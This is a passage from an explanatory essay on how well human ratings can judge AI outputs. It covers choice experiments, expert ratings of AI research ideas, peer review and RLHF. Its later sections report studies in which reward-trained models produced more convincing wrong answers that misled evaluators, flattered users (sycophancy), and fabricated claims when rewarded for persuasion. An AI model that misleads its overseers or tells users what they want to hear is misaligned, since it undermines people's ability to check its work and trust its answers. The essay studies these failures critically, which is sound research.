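A good proposer could do the conversion for her. For example, an AI system that offers two ways to store a company's data could give the yearly cost of each at low, normal and heavy use, instead of listing a subscription fee and a price per gigabyte. If one were cheaper at every level, the company's manager would see it immediately, or the system could remove the other before she looked. But she would have to trust the system's figures. The experiments with calculators also suggest that some people would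 ignore the totals unless they understood why the totals mattered.

### Sixteen options in rounds of four

Another way to help is to keep the same options but change the order in which people see them, as Massachusetts did on its own insurance exchange. Until late 2009, the site displayed 25 plans from six insurers at once. It then began asking people to pick a level of cover first and showed them six standardised plans at that level. According to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, buyers became more sensitive to costs, and some insurers' market shares changed by a factor of two. The new arrangement had a large effect on what people bought, but these results don't show how many ended up with a better plan.

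In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment that could measure whether people chose better. They gave 111 adults sets of 16 options, each a bet on a card drawn from a deck of 100. The deck contained 12 types of card in different numbers. Each option listed the types that would win $25, so the best option was the one with the highest chance of winning. That option won about 80% of the time, and the worst won about 34%.

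Finding the best option required some addition. One option with six winning card types won 68% of the time, while another with eight won only 48% of the time because its cards were rarer. But the best option didn't depend on taste, since anyone who wants $25 should prefer a higher chance of getting it.

Everyone used three procedures, in random order:

- **All at once:** choose from the 16 options together.
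- **Elimination:** choose from four options, then compare the winner with three new ones, and continue until all 16 have appeared.
- **Tournament:** choose one option from each of four groups of four, then choose among the four winners.

| | Picked the best option | Average loss compared with the best option | Liked it most | Liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 23% | $3.50 | 53% | 23% |
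| Elimination | 25% | $3.50 | 26% | 27% |
| Tournament | 36% | $3.00 | 21% | 50% |

People found the best option more often with the tournament than with either of the other procedures, and both differences were statistically clear. The gain was only about 50 cents in expected winnings, and the tournament took around 90% more time than choosing from all 16 options at once.

Elimination and the tournament both involved five decisions among four options, so group size can't explain why only the tournament helped. Part of the reason is that the best option has to be chosen only twice in a tournament, once in its own group and once in the final, but five times under elimination if it appears in the first group. People chose the best of the four options they saw a little under half the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have ended up with the best of all 16 about 23% of the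 time in the tournament and 16% under elimination.

People did better than that with both procedures, probably because someone who recognises a good option once tends to recognise it again. But elimination had a further problem because people favoured whatever they had already chosen. Besedeš and colleagues estimate that this bias was worth about ten percentage points, so an option with a 70% chance of winning that someone had picked in the previous round was about as attractive as a new option with an 80% chance. In the tournament, no option had that advantage, because every option in the final had already won a round.

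People were right 47% of the time when choosing among four options and only 23% of the time among 16, which the researchers see as consistent with choice overload. But as with the drones, the best option is harder to find in a larger set even without choice overload. Comparing the final choices is a fairer test, because the goal under every procedure is to find the best of the same 16 options.

Participants didn't recognise which procedure suited them. Of the 30 people who did best in the tournament, 73% said they preferred to see everything at once. In a fourth task, which people usually did with their favourite procedure, those who chose from all 16 options at once found the best one 15% of the time, compared with 40% for those who used the tournament. These groups were small and partly self-selected. Still, the results suggest that an AI system shouldn't rely on users to tell it how to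 present a long list. It may also be a mistake for a chatbot to keep asking whether a new draft is better than the user's current favourite, which is the same procedure as elimination.

Georgia Tech's *Choosing a cell phone, prescription drug plan or new car?* advises shoppers to divide the options into piles of four, pick the best from each pile, and choose among the winners. This should help someone whose mistakes are mostly slips, such as adding wrongly or overlooking an option. It would do little for an employee who believes that a low deductible always saves money, because she would pick the plan with the lowest deductible from every pile and end up with four finalists chosen for the same bad reason.

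## Rating AI-written research ideas before and after they are carried out

An employee could have found the cheaper health plan by adding up a few numbers, but nobody can calculate from a proposal whether a research idea will work. Rating research ideas therefore tests human judgment on something closer to the work Leike wants people to evaluate. Three researchers at Stanford University had experts rate proposals written by people and by an AI system, then paid other experts to carry out some of them.

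### Blind ratings of the proposals

For the first stage, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Most were PhD students or postdocs. Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea for a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve the code the models write. They spent 5.5 hours on average and earned $300 each, plus $1,000 if their idea was among the five rated highest.

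The AI system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then removed the duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. One group of 49 AI ideas came from the top of this ranking. The study's lead author picked a second group of 49 by hand from the same pool.

A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right half the time. 79 experts then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from, and spent about half an hour on each.

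| Average rating | Human ideas | AI ideas, AI's ranking | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas were rated as more novel than the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant in every analysis the researchers ran. The evidence for the other differences was weaker. The human writers also didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submission in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

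The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a large conference agreed 66% of the time.

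### A hundred hours of work on each idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang ran the second stage in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), where 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and was randomly assigned an idea from one of them, without learning who had written it. They had three months, worked for 103 hours on average, and submitted code and a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the results blind, on nearly the same scales as before.

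| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. But with only 43 ideas, the final gaps could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

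Some of the fall was probably due to chance. The 24 AI ideas had a rating of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in general, while the 19 human ideas had a rating of 4.8, compared with 5.1 for human ideas in general. New reviewers would probably have narrowed the gap between the two groups even without any experiments. But the AI ideas ended at 4.1, far below 5.5, so chance can't explain the whole fall.

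The early ratings were also little help in finding the best AI or human ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall ratings before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. These figures are rough because the groups were small, and a modest positive correlation is still possible. The later ratings were also opinions, although reviewers could base them on results.

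### What a proposal couldn't show its reader

The reviewers of the proposals didn't know whether the methods worked, so many assumed they would. One wrote that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the experiments, almost every set of reviews discussed the results. For example, a reviewer marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy.

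Some plans were also impractical. An AI proposal on adapting answers to different cultures included a plan to recruit native speakers to rate the answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

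Reviewers could have caught other problems earlier. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a search could have revealed. Reviewers of the proposals rarely mentioned missing comparisons with established methods or high computing costs, but reviewers of the finished papers often did. These problems may have been easier to notice in a completed experiment than in a plan that sounded promising.

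*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could tell which of two methods from published papers had scored better on a set of standard tests. Five experts considered each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, got 64.4% of the same pairs right and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than guessing. So the descriptions of the methods did contain clues about which would work better, but neither the experts nor the untrained models picked up on them.

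### Stronger models in 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and newer models can carry out much of a research project themselves. Several 2026 studies have examined the newer models' ideas, but none compares the same AI and human ideas before and after someone carries them out, so it isn't clear whether the gap persists.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated something like the first stage. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 50 for expected success and the papers scored 71. The gap in presentation was only 4 points. Reviewers rated the proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, above the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but still thought them less likely to succeed.

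In 2024, by contrast, reviewers expected the AI ideas to work slightly better. But the human entries were now published papers, whose authors had presumably dropped many ideas that failed. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written (along with 39% of the papers), so they may have marked some down for that reason. None of the six models was among the strongest available, and nobody carried out the proposals.

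*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. Other AI agents attempted all of them, and 412 ran. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new. Before any experiment ran, each model ranked its own five proposals. Its first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the proposal the model had written first. The study included no human ideas or human judges, so it can't show whether people would still overrate AI proposals, but it suggests that strong models also struggle to tell in advance which experiments are worth running.

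In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI research trailed human research in both ideas and execution, but the gap was much larger for ideas (an effect size of 2.23, compared with 0.90 for execution). *HindSight* (2026) checked AI-written ideas against papers that appeared later. It found that AI judges overvalued ideas that sounded novel and undervalued those that anticipated real research trends, so replacing human reviewers with AI ones may not solve the problem.

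If experiments take few resources and have a clear score, researchers can avoid judging proposals. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 tried to carry out several models' ideas for improving language model training. It got 42% to 78% of them to run, depending on the task and the model that proposed them. The best of 50 ideas from one model, Qwen3-235B, beat the existing method on both tasks, which could have happened even if most of the 50 were useless.

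### Picking ideas from a pool

When it isn't practical to try every idea, someone has to choose. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice in brainstorming, which rests on the assumption that having more ideas leads to better choices. People who produce more ideas also produce more good ones. But Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that earlier research found no link between how many ideas people have and how good their selected ideas are.

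In a 2010 paper, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe found that people selected ideas poorly mainly because they strongly preferred feasible and desirable ideas to original ones. Participants didn't choose better when they had to exclude ideas or rate each idea's quality. Telling them to pick creative or original ideas led to more original choices, but participants were less satisfied with those choices, which were also rated less effective.

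Groups are also poor at selecting ideas that are both original and feasible, according to Li and Baas in *Group idea generation and selection*. Wronska (2020) writes in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* that most attempts to help people select better ideas have failed, though relying on intuition may help.

The language researchers who rated proposals in 2024 seem to have had the opposite bias. Their overall ratings correlated 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. Perhaps they favoured novelty because they didn't have to carry out the ideas themselves, or because academic reviewers are used to looking for it. So a preference for feasible ideas isn't universal. It isn't always a mistake either, since a shop that needs shorter queues by Friday should prefer a dull idea that works. Telling people to choose original ideas specifies which quality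 to favour, but it doesn't help them find ideas that are better in every respect.

The Stanford study's lead author picked ideas by hand, and the results are slightly more encouraging. Thirty-two of his 49 choices differed from the AI system's, and his selection got an average overall rating of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the system's. However, those ratings came from reviewers who, like him, were judging proposals, so he may only have been good at predicting what other experts would like.

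### Agreement between peer reviewers

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike uses peer review to argue that judging research works even when the judgments are noisy. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write but only 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each). Even so, committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

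The 77% comes from an experiment at the 2021 conference, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The organisers sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees, without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%.

That sounds like strong agreement, but most papers get rejected, so two committees would often agree by luck. Suppose each accepts a quarter of the papers at random. Both accept a given paper with probability $0.25^2$ and both reject it with probability $0.75^2$, so they agree with probability

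$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 62.5\%$$

A common correction, called Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

$$\frac{0.77 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.39$$

The whole conference accepted 25.6% of submissions, which is close to a quarter, but the committees accepted an average of only 22.7% of the papers in the experiment. The lower rate raises chance agreement to 64.9% and reduces the corrected figure to about 0.35. That is still slightly too high, because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing early reviews, and each withdrawal counts as an agreement. Without those papers, the figure is about 0.31.

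Leike also writes that committees agreed 94% of the time on papers chosen for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's highest honours. This figure apparently comes from the same experiment, and it is weak evidence that committees agree on which papers are best. One committee in each pair chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Committees that picked so few papers at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because neither would honour nearly all the rest. In 26 of the 54 cases where one committee honoured a paper, the other rejected it.

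Agreement also isn't accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but their decisions would still be bad. The experts who compared pairs of methods show the difference in practice. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, about the same as conference reviewers, although the majority was right only half the time. (Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.)

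To check the reviewers' accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that papers submitted to the 2014 conference had received seven years later. Review scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale) among 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers that they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. One rejected paper got more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, though, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

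### What a weak signal is worth

Leike accepts that peer review is noisy but argues that reviewers get a meaningful signal for about a hundredth of the effort that went into the paper. The corrected figures still support a version of this claim. At the 2021 conference, if one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it, compared with 15% if the first had rejected it. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that any real ability to predict results could be valuable because it helps researchers decide which experiments to run first.

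Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals and can carry out only one. If three people each read every proposal for 32 minutes, the Stanford reviewers' average, they spend about 13 hours in total. If their average rating has a correlation of 0.25 with how good the ideas are, then by the formula used earlier for the drones, the proposal they rate highest will on average be 0.36 standard deviations better than one picked at random.

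The laboratory could instead carry out two random ideas and keep the better one. That would improve the result by 0.56 standard deviations if the experiments show which idea is better, but it would take about 103 extra hours. Reading the proposals therefore improves the result about five times as much per hour, even though the readers are poor judges.

But the Stanford results don't rule out a correlation of zero, and in that case the 13 hours of reading would be wasted. The laboratory could improve its odds of choosing well by spending a few hours on a small trial of each idea, since the main thing the reviewers lacked was results.

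## Rating chatbot answers, and answers trained to win approval

The reviewers of research proposals had to imagine results that nobody had produced yet. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer can read the finished product, but she may not know whether it is true. Developers also use such ratings to train the chatbot, so it matters which qualities people rate highly and what happens once an AI system learns to earn high ratings.

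### Stated priorities and 29,347 ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they wanted from a chatbot with the answers they rated highly, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much each of seven attributes mattered to them. On average, they rated being helpful (90) and being factual and informative (89) highest, and reflecting their own values (54) lowest.

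They then held about six conversations each. In every conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

Chen and colleagues used software to measure 12 features of each answer's text. Seven stood in for the attributes in the survey, and the other five were things the survey hadn't asked about. Here is how much the rating changed, on average, when some of these features rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same:

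| Feature of the answer | Survey attribute it stood for | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpful and relevant | +3.7 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| No cut-off or repeated text | Well written | +1.6 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safe | about 0 |

Together, the five features that weren't in the survey predicted ratings at least as well as the seven that represented what people said they wanted. Length mattered most, though it wasn't in the survey.

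Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one often had room for something useful. Chen and colleagues didn't check which answers were correct, so they can't say how often people rewarded length for its own sake.

### Poor measures of good answers

Participants who cared more about an attribute did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the text feature that stood for it. Chen and colleagues argue that this is partly because of the text features chosen, so it may not mean that people don't know what they want. To measure whether an answer was "factual and informative", for example, the software counted numbers and capitalised words. An answer full of names and dates can be wrong, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was. They did tend to see longer answers as more factual.

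Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute by people's impressions, using other participants' ratings of each model. People's priorities then matched their own ratings of the models better. For example, people who put creativity relatively high gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. The match disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

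So the stated priorities did have an influence, but a small one of less than one rating point, compared with 5.6 for length. The second measure also describes a model's general reputation rather than the particular answer on the screen, and it is less noisy than a word count because it averages many people's impressions. Some of the improvement may come from that.

### Asking for a shorter answer

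The researchers learned more from specific requests than from broad priorities. Participants could comment on each conversation, and a software search of these comments found that 7% of people had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining a rating they had already given.

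Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all her other conversations would give length almost no weight. That is an extrapolation, and the software detected only about a fifth of such requests. Still, people seem able to specify a concrete feature like length fairly accurately once some answers have annoyed them. Their rankings of the seven attributes had no detectable relation to how much they rewarded length. The car buyers Ding and colleagues studied also did well at writing instructions, and they too could name concrete features.

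Neither requests nor ratings helped much in predicting a particular person's next choice. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order. Adding a person's comments from her other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information, including her earlier ratings, raised it more. Improving the general model raised it by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in how much they liked long answers, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste reliably. Claude had learned a lot about a person's taste for risk from two well-chosen lotteries, but chatbot answers differ in many more ways than lotteries do.

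### Defending an answer you rejected

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It also happens with moral and political opinions, although people notice between a third and a half of those swaps.

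Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on 50 people who were comparing chatbot answers, as raters do for RLHF. Each person judged 20 pairs. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked why. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

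People probably noticed the swaps more often than the 9% suggests, because only an explicit objection counted as noticing. Overall, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Nine participants who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid online workers may also see little point in objecting when they notice a swap.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless either. In normal rating work nobody swaps the answers, so the developer records the choice the person made. But the experiment does show that written reasons are a poor check on ratings, since people can write equally plausible reasons for the opposite choice. Wu also cites studies in which a swap changed what people chose later, or how they intended to vote. Those results fit Slovic's idea of constructed preferences.

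*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether ratings are stable, in which ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. The raters' slight preferences were inconsistent enough that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

Raters also disagree with each other. Wu's participants matched the labels already in the dataset 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most major RLHF papers don't report how well their raters agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

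Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu had 15 language models compare answers, then calmly and falsely told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread their reasoning in this test. When Wu had them give only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

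The models were much more vulnerable to pressure. When the user correctly reported a model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give in less often.

### From ratings to a trained chatbot

RLHF works on a language model much as it worked on Hopper. People choose between answers instead of clips, and the same formula links their choices to rewards. The model can already write many different answers to the same message, each with some probability. Training makes the answers with high rewards more likely, but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

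Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result of this training in the ideal case:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities of writing answer $y$ before and after training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose the model can write two answers that are equally likely before training, and one earns 1 more reward than the other. With $\beta = 1$, training raises that answer's probability from 50% to 73%. With $\beta = 3$, training raises it to 95%.

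The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The model will write more of whatever kind of answer raters prefer, whether true, long or flattering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes positive human feedback as "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour".

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point. It took 16% wrong labels to halve the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than flipping those on the clearest 30%. This is worrying because raters are probably least consistent on close pairs.

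When Wu flipped half of the labels, which left no information in them, the small reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. So developers can't assume that a reward model's preference for length comes from the raters.

A person who misjudges an answer makes a single mistake, but if her ratings train the proposer, it can learn to repeat whatever misled her. The simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object was an early example. Those researchers could see the problem once they looked properly, but a wrong answer to a hard question may be harder to spot.

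### More approval without more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first controlled demonstration of this with human judges. It tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no attempt to produce a deceptive model, would make wrong answers harder for people to catch.

In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage. It picked one of two answers and argued for it. Then 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) long and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own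 test cases. People earned more for correct judgments, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model with a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who usually tried a couple of simple cases.

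| | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The answers themselves hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness on questions fell by 1.8 percentage points with the general reward. People approved of the trained model more often because its mistakes were more convincing. Its arguments were more coherent, and its faulty programs were harder to read. With the task-specific reward, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

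Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the higher error rate wasn't due to lack of effort. Nor was it due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators did worse, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people much less often, so the flawed reward was responsible rather than reward training in general.

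### Stories with the ending cut off

A later examination of the code weakens the evidence from this experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that during training the software had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. For roughly 87% of the questions, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The trained model picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

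Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, questions with the general reward. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall.

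Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything either. But they didn't mention the cuts in their paper, and presented the training as standard practice. The programming task had a milder version of the issue, because the software cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions.

The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would still fool people. They also didn't retrain the programming model.

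The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is still informative about cases where the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. In that situation, the model could earn more reward only by sounding more convincing. When the questions are about a short story, a developer can avoid this by supplying the whole story. It is harder to avoid when a question is too hard for both the model and its judges, which worries people who want AI systems to do alignment research.

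### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can produce misleading answers, and say it already has in products trained on users' reactions. One well-known failure of training on feedback is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy."

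Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models. For about 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed got the higher average score.

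They then generated new replies without telling the model whether to agree, and picked the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, the pick agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So a single set of ratings can make a chatbot more honest on most questions and less honest on the rest, and an average over all questions would hide the decline.

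The size of the effect also depends on how unsure the model is before training. If $p$ is the chance that it initially agrees with the mistake, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, by the formula above. This is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to agree or disagree, but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Training therefore does little to increase sycophancy in a model that already knows the answer and sticks to it.

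Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed any reward for accuracy. They had small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for how far they moved an AI juror towards convicting. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record. Over 100 training steps with a juror that started out sceptical, made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also made up more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

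This was a harsher test than ordinary RLHF, and no human listened to the arguments. But it suggests that a model can produce more falsehoods without lying deliberately. Wei and colleagues later asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, and the models became worse at recognising that the claims were invented as training went on. Penalising misconduct and giving the models guidance on honest persuasion helped, but didn't fully solve the problem.

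### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply this reasoning to Leike's hope that people can supervise alignment research by judging it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that such a plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work.

Some tasks have no clear test of success. People judge some of these well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgment of others is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues put an important part of alignment research in this second group, namely deciding what a set of safety tests implies about how an AI system would behave in situations too dangerous to try out.

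Suppose developers train an AI researcher on human approval of such work. Training reduces the types of mistakes that reviewers catch but not those they miss, and missed mistakes that make the work look better become more common. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimises AI research for approval more strongly.

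They add that reviewers may also struggle because an AI system can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. The system can also produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully, and its papers may share a hidden flaw.

Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, that chance is 30%. A reviewer could check every paper without noticing that they share an assumption.

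In most of science, later results expose bad judgments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may happen too late here, because the later result could be a dangerous system that someone has already released.

Their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that many mistakes by current AI systems are still fairly easy to catch. The argument applies most strongly where human approval is the main reward. Reviewers' blind spots matter less where a computer can check the work, as with many programs and proofs, but only if the check is complete. In the 2024 study, the check was two easy tests, and programs rewarded for passing them still misled the students.

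### When the highest score goes to a wrong answer

A small example shows how selecting for approval can first help and then do harm. Suppose that a chatbot writes three kinds of answer to a difficult question, and a rater scores them out of 10:

| Kind of answer | How often the chatbot writes it | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 8 |
| Wrong, and looks wrong | 40% | 3 |
| Wrong, but looks even better than a right answer | 5% | 9 |

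The rater recognises most wrong answers and overrates only one in 20 of all the answers she sees. Suppose the chatbot writes $n$ answers and returns the one she scores highest. It returns an overrated answer if at least one of the $n$ is overrated, which has probability $1 - 0.95^n$. It returns an obviously wrong answer only if all $n$ are obviously wrong, which has probability $0.4^n$. Otherwise the answer is right.

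| Answers to choose from | Average score of the pick | Chance that it is right | Share of wrong picks that the rater overrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 55% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 74% | 38% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 79% | 88% |
| 16 | 8.6 | 44% | almost 100% |
| 64 | 9.0 | 4% | almost 100% |

With four answers to choose from, her ratings make the chatbot much more accurate, but she mistakes 88% of the remaining wrong answers for excellent ones. With 16, the chatbot is less accurate than it was without her help, and with 64 it is almost always wrong. The scores she gives keep rising, so she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

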